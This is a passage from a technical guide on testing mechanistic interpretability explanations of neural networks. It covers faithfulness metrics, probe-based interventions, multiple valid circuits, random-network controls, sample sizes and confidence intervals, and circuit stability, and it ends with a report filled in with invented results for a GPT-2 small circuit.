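These small networks can't write explanations in words. To grade metrics for such explanations, *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) edits what an ordinary language model treats as true. Suppose one edited copy of the model treats Berlin as the capital of France and another treats London as the capital. Asked whether Paris is the capital of France, both copies should say no, but for different reasons. The explanation "No, because Berlin is the capital of France" is then faithful to the first copy and unfaithful to the second.

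A good metric should give the faithful explanation the higher score. *Diagnosticity* is the share of pairs for which it does, so a metric that assigns scores at random gets about 0.5. An earlier preprint of the paper reports these results for fact-checking questions, using metrics that alter the explanation and measure how far the model's confidence changes, and one that compares which input words mattered:

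| Metric | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Replace the explanation with dots ("filler tokens") | 0.824 | 0.280 |
| Cut the explanation short | 0.752 | 0.416 |
| Insert mistakes | 0.493 | 0.405 |
| Paraphrase the explanation | 0.561 | 0.563 |
| Compare the words behind the answer and the explanation | 0.559 | 0.598 |

The filler-token metric is the best of the five on Qwen and the worst on Gemma. It replaces each explanation with dots, which are much the same every time, so it probably gives a higher score to the explanation that leaves the model more confident in its answer. On Gemma, that was usually the unfaithful explanation.

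The overall ranking also changed between versions of the paper. In the preprint, paraphrasing beat chance most often, and many scores were no better than chance. In the version published in November 2025, Zaman and Srivastava report that filler tokens did best overall, though performance still varied by task and model. A developer should therefore test any of these metrics on the model in question before using it.

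In both versions, metrics with continuous scores generally do better than those that only label an explanation "faithful" or "unfaithful". In the preprint, the yes-or-no version of the filler-token metric scored 0.008 on Qwen, against 0.824 for the continuous version. Such a low score can reflect ties rather than wrong choices, because Zaman and Srivastava count a tie as a failure, and a yes-or-no metric ties when it labels both explanations unfaithful. A metric would score 0.02 if it tied on 98 of 100 pairs and chose correctly on the other two. That metric rarely distinguishes between the two explanations, which is a real weakness, but it never chooses the wrong one, and 0.5 isn't the right baseline for it.

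The answer key is also less certain than one from a compiled program, because an edit may not take effect. The researchers made their main edits by stating the new fact in the prompt, then checked whether the model gave the faithful explanation a higher likelihood per word than the unfaithful one. It nearly always did on fact-checking, but did so less than half the time on questions about analogies between cities and countries, which the researchers attribute to the edits contradicting well-known facts. If the key labels only 40% of pairs correctly, a perfect metric scores 0.4 and one that is always wrong scores 0.6, so the results for that task are weak evidence about the metrics' quality.

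Even a successful check shows only which sentence the model rates as more likely, not whether that fact led to its answer. A copy that rates Berlin as the more likely capital could still answer no for another reason.

### Checking what an intervention removed

Ordinary models can also provide a partial answer key for interventions on activations. In *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024) studied BERT on sentences such as "the boy with the keys locks the door", with the verb hidden. To predict the correct verb form, BERT has to match it to the singular "boy" rather than the plural "keys". An experimenter can train a classifier, called a *probe*, to read the subject's number from an activation, then alter the activation until the probe classifies the subject as plural. But the experimenter can't use the same probe to check whether the change worked,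 because the activation was altered to produce that result.

Canby and colleagues therefore trained separate *validation probes* on different sentences. One reads the number of the subject and the other reads the number of the noun just before the verb. They balanced the training sentences so that neither number predicted the other. The validation probes give two scores:

- *Completeness* is how close the target reading comes to what the experimenter intended. (For circuits, the word means that nothing is missing.)
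- *Selectivity* is how little the other reading changes, as a share of the largest change possible.

Suppose the experimenter intervenes to make "boy" read as plural, and the validation probe then gives "plural" a probability of 0.9. Completeness is 0.9. The intervention also lowers the probability that "keys" is plural from 0.8 to 0.6. It could have fallen by 0.8 at most, so selectivity is 1 − 0.2 ÷ 0.8 = 0.75. The researchers define *reliability* as the harmonic mean of the two scores, which is 0.82 here. An intervention that does nothing has perfect selectivity but low completeness, and the harmonic mean keeps its reliability low.

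Here are the results for BERT's last layer, with each method at its most reliable strength:

| Method | What it does | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlterRep | Pushes the activation to the other value along straight directions | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| FGSM | Follows the slope of a non-linear probe | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| INLP | Deletes the directions that carry the number | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
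| RLACE | Deletes as few directions as possible | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.43 |

No method was reliable in every layer. The non-linear methods did best in layers 1 to 9 and AlterRep in layers 10 to 12. More reliable interventions tended to change BERT's choice of verb more often. This fits the idea that BERT uses whether the subject is singular or plural to choose the verb, and that a weak intervention can make a property look less important than it is.

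AlterRep and INLP use the same classifiers, yet their completeness scores are far apart. Canby and colleagues point out that every English noun has a grammatical number, so deleting the number, as INLP does, produces an activation that matches no sentence. The validation probes were not trained on such activations and may misclassify them, so INLP's low score could be partly due to the probes' errors. The probes also measure what they can extract from an activation, which may differ from what BERT's later layers use.

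*Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (2026) applies the same scores to Llama 3 8B and Pythia 70M. It reports perfect completeness for its new method, and higher reliability than three older methods on all but one set of sentences. Perfect completeness means only that the validation probe's output fully matched the intended result.

Even in an ordinary model, the correct result of one intervention is known exactly. Tanyel and Ayvaz prove that copying the activations at every position of a layer from one run into another has the same effect as replacing the whole input, provided that the inputs have the same length and later layers read only from that layer. If an experimenter's code gives any other result, the code has an error. The proof doesn't cover copying only part of a layer. In their film-review example, where the two inputs differ in two words, copying the activations at either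 word alone at layer 2 moved the answer only about half as far as replacing the whole input.

### When many explanations pass

Checking a test against a known mechanism assumes that the network has only one correct explanation. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux and colleagues tested this assumption on networks so small that they could check every candidate circuit. Their main example is a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each that computes XOR, a function that is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true.

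They first ran every possible circuit with the rest of the network removed, and found 85 that answered perfectly. For each one, they listed the ways to read its neurons as logic gates, such as "both inputs are true", that fitted the neurons' activations. There were 535.8 readings per circuit on average, or 45,543 altogether. They also started from two algorithms for XOR and searched for groups of neurons that matched the algorithms' intermediate steps. They found 159 matches with perfect IIA, including some for each algorithm.

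A small invented network shows how one neuron can have two readings:

| Inputs | *h*₁ | *h*₂ | *h*₃ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither true | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| One true | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Both true | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The output is 0.8*h*₁ − 1.8*h*₂ − 0.2*h*₃ + 0.2, and anything above 0.5 counts as true. If we set the threshold for *h*₁ between 0 and 1, *h*₁ means "at least one input is true", and the network computes "at least one, but not both" from *h*₁ and *h*₂. If we set it between 1 and 2, *h*₁ means "both are true", and the network computes "not both, and not neither" from *h*₁ and *h*₃. Both interpretations fit every number in the table.

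A swap can tell these two readings apart. Suppose we copy the value of *h*₁ from a run with no true inputs into a run with one. On the "both" reading, *h*₁ is off in each run, so the output should stay true. On the "at least one" reading, the output should become false. The actual output is 0.2, which is false, so the "both" reading is wrong. Méloux and colleagues didn't require the 45,543 readings to pass swaps of this kind, so some of them would probably fail.

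The 85 circuits had also passed only a sufficiency test. The completeness and minimality tests would presumably reject some of them, such as circuits with idle parts. The 159 matches are harder to dismiss because they passed swap tests. Some of them may not conflict, though, because a value can pass through several places in turn, and swapping it at any of them may work equally well. Two different algorithms with perfect scores in the same network are a more serious problem.

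As the hidden layers widened from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 when the search began with circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when it began with algorithms. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one match, and none had exactly one reading of one circuit. Training a network on several functions at once reduced the number of explanations, but only up to about four functions.

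It is unclear whether large models have the same problem. Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones, and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers. They take this as a sign that the problem doesn't disappear with scale. But those layers have only three neurons each, so the part they searched was itself a tiny network.

One reply is to make the criteria stricter. Choosing the smallest circuit wouldn't be enough, since many candidates are about equally small, and one extra neuron is a poor reason to reject a completely different explanation. Méloux and colleagues would rather require an explanation to account for every part of the network, including a causal reason for each part it leaves out. They also recommend testing an explanation against several different criteria instead of optimising one. The extra swaps in *InterpBench* enforce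 something similar to the requirement to account for every part, but during training.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) adds that the remedy should depend on why several explanations fit. If there is too little evidence to choose between them, it helps to allow only certain explanations, such as simple ones. If the network has several mechanisms that can each do the same job, like the interchangeable parts a and b in the earlier example, researchers need more targeted interventions.

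The other reply is to accept several explanations as long as people can use each one to predict and control the network well enough for their purpose. Physicists treat the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of classical mechanics similarly, since the two describe the world differently but make identical predictions. This is sensible when the explanations agree on every intervention that matters to the user. But the two readings of *h*₁ disagreed once somebody swapped it, and a developer who relied on the wrong one would have expected the swap to do nothing.

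## Controls, sampling error and what to report

When nobody knows a model's mechanism, a faithfulness score of 0.8 means little until we know what score the same procedure gives a wrong explanation and how much the score would change with another batch of prompts.

### Comparisons that give a score its meaning

Suppose an explanation names ten heads, and ablating them lowers the logit difference by 2. Ablating ten other heads might lower it by 1.8, because almost any damage hurts a network. The tester should therefore repeat the ablation on random components, matching their number and the size of the change in activations. If ablating the named heads moves an activation by a distance of 6 and ablating the random ones moves it by 2, the larger change may explain the larger effect. The tester should also use more than one random set, because results can vary between sets. In Kendiukhov's gene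 model, ablating 20 random heads did harm, while ablating 50 had no detectable effect.

Wang and colleagues ablated the SAE features that a model's direct answer shares with its written reasoning. In a variant, they also ablated an equal number of random features that were active only in the direct run. This lowered the answer's probability hardly any further, which they take as a sign that the shared features are complete. The evidence is modest, because a random draw can easily miss one important feature among many unimportant ones.

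Another control is to run the whole method on a network with random weights, as Heap and colleagues did with SAEs. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes its title from a similar case in neuroscience. In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. Using the standard analysis of the time, they found parts of its brain that predicted the emotions in the pictures.

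The paper turns the comparison into a significance test. The tester applies the method to *B* randomised networks and counts how many score at least as high as the real one:

*p* = (1 + that count) ÷ (*B* + 1)

With 20 random networks the lowest possible *p* is 1/21, or about 0.048, and with 100 it is about 0.0099.

One of the paper's experiments trained classifiers to predict the sentiment of film reviews from BERT's activations. The classifiers did much better than guessing at every layer of the trained model, but at no layer did they do significantly better than classifiers trained on 100 randomly initialised copies. The words of a review already carry its sentiment, and enough of that information survives a pass through random layers for a classifier to detect it. For parts of speech, only classifiers on the middle layers did better than those on the random copies.

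Which parts of a model to randomise depends on the question. In a third experiment, researchers used classifiers to predict the latitude and longitude of places from Pythia-160m's activations. They kept the trained word vectors and randomised only the later layers, so the comparison with the trained model measured what those layers add. The word vectors alone accounted for about 45% of the variation in location. Random layers reduced this to about 38% by the end of the network, while the trained layers raised it slightly.

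A tester also needs inputs on which the claim predicts no effect. Ablating a circuit for ruling out repeated names shouldn't change how the model completes "The capital of France is". If it does, either the circuit has a more general function or the ablation damages the model's processing in general.

A test that finds no effect may be too weak to detect one, so its sensitivity needs to be checked. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) found no reliable evidence that Pythia models use different computations to copy common and rare words. To show that their tests could detect such a difference, they trained small transformers to copy from the prompt after one cue and to answer from memory after another. Ablations confirmed that copying and recall relied on different components in these transformers, and the tests detected the difference. They also reported the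 smallest effect that their main test would detect 80% of the time, which was 0.013 to 0.026 in accuracy, depending on the model.

Finally, researchers should test an explanation on different prompts from the ones they used to produce it. Lee and colleagues cite a "refusal" feature that was found using chat-formatted text and failed to carry over to ordinary web text. Putting new names into old templates is a weak version of this control, so it is safer to hold out whole templates. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, found a separate circuit for each of 1,000 prompts on which GPT-2 small had to match a verb to its subject. The circuits fell into two groups according to the prompts' templates. They overlapped a good deal within each group and almost not at all between groups.

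### How many tests a score needs

An explanation that predicts 45 of 50 swaps scores 90%, but another 50 swaps might well give a different figure. Hoeffding's inequality limits how different. If each test gives a score between 0 and 1 and the *n* tests are independent, the chance that their average misses the true average by more than ε is at most 2*e*^(−2*n*ε²). Setting this chance to δ and solving for *n* gives

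*n* ≥ ln(2/δ) ÷ (2ε²)

For 95% confidence, δ is 0.05 and ln(2/δ) is about 3.69. Estimating a score to within 0.05 then takes 738 tests, and estimating it to within 0.01 takes 18,445, because five times the precision requires 25 times as many tests. With 50 tests the margin is 0.19, so the true score could be as low as 71% when the measured score is 90%.

Hoeffding's bound gives a wide interval because it allows for the most variable scores possible. When each test is scored as right or wrong, the exact binomial calculation gives a narrower interval, here about 78% to 97%.

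Neither calculation helps if the tests aren't independent samples of what the claim covers. A thousand prompts from 15 templates provide a lot of evidence about whether the explanation holds for new names in those templates, but very little about whether it holds for a new template.

Testing many components causes a different problem, because some can pass by chance. Suppose none of GPT-2 small's 144 heads matters for some behaviour, and a researcher tests each at the 5% level. About 7 will pass anyway (144 × 0.05 = 7.2). The salmon's brain seemed to respond because the analysis made a great many comparisons and didn't correct for them.

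The simplest correction, Bonferroni's, divides the 5% significance level by the number of heads tested, so each of the 144 heads has to reach *p* < 0.00035. Estimating all 144 scores to within 0.05 then takes 1,732 tests per head instead of 738. The random-network test needs at least 2,879 random networks to reach a *p* that low. It often takes less computation to scan the heads on one set of prompts, pick a single candidate and test it on new prompts, where the ordinary 5% level applies.

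### What more data can't fix

Correcting for multiple comparisons was enough for the salmon. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues that it won't be enough for neural networks. The paper treats an explanation as a statistical estimate, which depends on three choices: the interventions whose results it should predict, the kinds of explanation allowed, and the measure of error. An estimate can then go wrong in four ways:

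- The sample is too small or the analysis too noisy.
- No explanation of the allowed kind fits well.
- Several incompatible explanations fit equally well.
- The measured quantity isn't the one in the claim, as when a researcher reports that a layer computes something that is merely decodable from it.

More tests fix only the first problem. Comparison with random networks detects much of the last. The paper treats the third as the deepest. In the earlier network with interchangeable parts *a* and *b*, a million further sufficiency tests would not distinguish between {*a*, *c*}, {*b*, *c*} and {*a*, *b*, *c*}. A researcher who has run only those tests should report all three circuits. Adding other kinds of intervention can only shorten that list.

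According to the paper, someone who believes that a network implements one true algorithm can accept all this, because finding that algorithm still requires evidence that distinguishes it from other candidates.

### Circuits that change with the data

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured how much a circuit depends on the prompts used to find it. They used attribution patching with averaged slopes to search for circuits in GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama 3.2 1B on three standard tasks. From each dataset they drew 100 *bootstrap* samples of the same size as the original, with replacement, so some prompts repeat and others are left out. They measured the overlap between two circuits by the Jaccard index, the number of connections they share divided by the number that appear in either.

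| What changed | Mean overlap | Prompts where circuit and model gave different answers |
|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap samples | 0.561 | 44% |
| New datasets of the same kind | 0.790 | 30% |
| Paraphrased prompts | 0.799 | 15% |

Two circuits of 100 connections with an overlap of 0.561 share about 72 connections. Resampling old data changed the circuits more than collecting new data did, which is odd because a bootstrap is supposed to imitate new data. The rows also don't cover the same tasks, because one task had no paraphrases. The ranking is therefore less certain than the finding that circuits vary.

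Part of the cause is that a connection's effect differs from prompt to prompt. In GPT-2, the standard deviation of the exact effect was often close to half its average, and for the faster slope-based estimates it often exceeded the average. If the standard deviation is half the mean, averaging over 100 prompts gives a standard error of 5% of the mean. The search keeps only connections above a cutoff, so if many lie close to it, even errors this small affect which ones are kept.

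Changing the search settings had larger effects. For the indirect-object task in the chat version of Llama, the overlap between one circuit and the typical circuit was 0.071. The two circuits had nine and six connections and shared one. But neither gave the model's answer on more than about 31% of prompts, so we can't infer from their disagreement whether good circuits would disagree.

In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) tried 15,840 combinations of settings on GPT-2 small's indirect-object task, taking every setting from published code. Of these, 7,561 produced a circuit, and the median overlap between two circuits was 4%. Mahale also turned each circuit into the kind of statement a company might file under the EU's AI Act. About 48% of the statements attributed the behaviour mainly to early layers and 44% to late ones.

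Some of this disagreement arises because the circuits varied in size, from 10 to 10,000 connections. A circuit of 10 connections can't have an overlap above 0.01 with a circuit of 1,000. When Mahale compared only circuits of equal size, their layers still differed 27% of the time, compared with 38% for random circuits.

That comparison depended heavily on holding circuit size fixed. With all sizes mixed, and size included in the statement, random circuits looked more consistent than real ones, disagreeing 68% of the time compared with 73% for real circuits. A large random circuit touches every head and MLP in the model, so it always produces the same statement. The study covers only one model and one task. Also, a setting that makes sense in one published program may make little sense when combined with settings from another.

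A low overlap can also mean that one circuit contains the other. A circuit of 50 connections inside a circuit of 100 has an overlap of only 0.5. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) therefore reports how much of the smaller circuit lies within the larger. For the indirect-object task, the typical overlap between runs was 0.53, but 93% of the smaller circuit was in the larger one. The paper also gives the chance level, and 0.53 is 205 times the overlap expected between random circuits of those sizes.

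Circuits with different connections may also do the same thing. Makou and colleagues extracted 75 circuits for copying common and rare words. The circuits differed in structure, but connections found only with one group of words also helped with the others. In every model except the smallest, the connections shared by most groups recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Mahale found almost no agreement between circuits' functions, but that study varied the search method and the circuit size, while Makou and colleagues kept the method fixed and varied the words.

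Better methods and larger samples can reduce the variation. Wu and colleagues changed how a search weights the slopes along the path between two inputs, and circuits from different samples then overlapped at least as much as before, and often more. In image models, *Seeing Through Circuits* (2026) found that overlap rose steadily with the number of images, and *Certified Circuits* (2026) reports a mean overlap of 0.973 between runs of a method designed for stability. But stability doesn't make a circuit correct, since a method that always returned the same wrong circuit would have an overlap of 1.

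Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest a mean overlap of 0.8 over at least 100 bootstrap samples as the minimum for calling a circuit stable. Reporting the measured overlap alongside the circuit sizes and the overlap expected by chance matters more than the exact threshold.

### Intervals that allow for watching

Hoeffding's interval assumes that the tester chose the number of tests in advance. In practice, people look at the results after 100 tests, then 500, and stop when the score looks good. Each look is another chance to stop on a score that is high by luck. Asiaee adapts statistical methods that remain valid however often the tester looks.

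The simplest correction for checking results during testing spreads the risk of error, δ = 5%, over all possible stopping points, allowing 6δ/(π²*n*²) at the *n*th test. These amounts add up to δ even if the testing never ends. At 2,000 tests, the correction widens the margin of error from 0.030 to 0.070.

A second method usually gives much narrower intervals. A hypothetical gambler bets on each result against the hypothesis that the true average is some value, such as 0.90. If the hypothesis is correct, the bets are fair, and the chance of ever turning one dollar into twenty is at most 5%. The tester can therefore reject any average against which the gambler's money grows twentyfold, which happens quickly when the results hardly vary.

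Asiaee reports that betting cut the number of tests by a factor of 10 to 30. Showing that a pruned network for recognising handwritten digits had a fidelity of at least 0.90 took 64 tests instead of 1,141. The reduction is relative to the wide interval above and would be smaller for scores that vary a lot.

Asiaee's recovery scores for circuits in GPT-2 small differed by little more than 0.01. After 2,000 tests, their margin of error was about 0.070 by the first method, which is too wide to rank the circuits, and 0.005 by betting. With the narrower intervals, the 13-head circuit is reliably better than the 7-head circuit (0.972 against 0.959), but the circuits with 9, 11 and 13 heads still can't be told apart.

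A comparison on the digit network also depended on the choice of interval. Merging neurons beat removing random ones by 0.033, which is well within the first method's margin of 0.067 but outside the betting method's margin of 0.016. "No supported difference" can therefore mean simply that the interval was too wide to detect one.

Testers tend to run more tests of a kind that has just failed. A plain average then understates the explanation's score, but weighting the results corrects this. Suppose the explanation always fails on one kind of intervention, which makes up 10% of the stated population, and always succeeds on the rest, so its true score is 0.90. If the tester draws 70% of tests from the stated population and 30% from the failing kind, only 63% of tests succeed. The successful kinds make up 90% of the population but only 63% of the tests, so each success gets a weight of 0.90 ÷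 0.63, and the weighted average is 0.90.

The correction works, but targeting likely failures didn't reduce the number of tests needed in Asiaee's own comparison. Showing that a poor explanation scored below 0.70 took a median of 88 tests with ordinary random sampling and 118 with a sampler that learned from past failures. Showing that a good explanation scored at least 0.90 took medians of 1,217 and 3,800, respectively. Targeting likely failures is still a sensible way to collect examples of failures.

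### What a certificate leaves open

All these intervals describe the average result of a stated intervention on a stated population of inputs. Asiaee says explicitly that they don't show whether the intervention was the right one. For example, the betting interval around the recovery score of the three name-mover heads is very narrow, but that test restores values from a clean run, so it doesn't measure sufficiency.

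The choice of intervention can affect a fidelity score far more than sampling error does. One pruned digit network had a fidelity of 0.990 when each test swapped about a tenth of its retained neurons and 0.689 when each test swapped about half. With enough tests, a tester could certify either number. A swap that works through a dormant pathway can also have a perfect score with an arbitrarily narrow confidence interval.

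### A filled-in report

Here is an example with invented results for a 12-head circuit in GPT-2 small. Each score is the share of 1,000 tests that succeeded, and the tester fixed the number of tests in advance. Dividing the 5% risk among the three scores gives each a Hoeffding margin of 0.049. "Close" means within a quarter of the intact model's logit difference.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | These 12 heads, with all MLPs intact, make GPT-2 small prefer the name that appears once to the name that appears twice. |
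| Inputs | New prompts from ten templates that played no part in the search. The intervals cover new names in these templates, not new templates. |
| Intervention | Replace a head's output with its mean over prompts that contain three different names. |
| Sufficiency | 0.86 (0.81 to 0.91). With all other heads ablated, the circuit's logit difference is close to the model's. |
| Completeness | 0.58 (0.53 to 0.63). After removing the same random, non-empty set of circuit heads from both, circuit and model are still close. |
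| Minimality | 0.91 (0.86 to 0.96). Removing a random circuit head, after other heads chosen during the search, has a larger effect than removing a random outside head. |
| Random heads | The best of 100 random sets, matched for the number of heads in each layer, has a sufficiency of 0.09 (*p* = 0.01). Ablating the circuit lowers the logit difference by 1.1, while random changes of the same size lower it by 0.2. |
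| Random weights | The same search on 20 randomised copies of GPT-2 reaches a sufficiency of 0.14 at most (*p* = 0.048). |
| No predicted effect | Ablating the circuit changes 2% of answers to questions about capital cities. Ablating random heads changes 3%. |
| Code check | Copying a whole layer at every position gives the same output as replacing the prompt. |
| Stability | Mean overlap over 100 bootstrap samples is 0.74, against 0.04 for random sets of 12 heads. Nine heads appear in at least 95 samples. |
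| Known failures | Sufficiency falls to 0.31 when the prompt repeats both names. The worst set found in a search for incompleteness leaves a gap of 2.6 logits. One head in layer 7 has no more effect than a random head. |

A developer could use this circuit to study how the model can choose the right name. Given the completeness score, though, ablating the 12 heads may not stop the model from choosing it.
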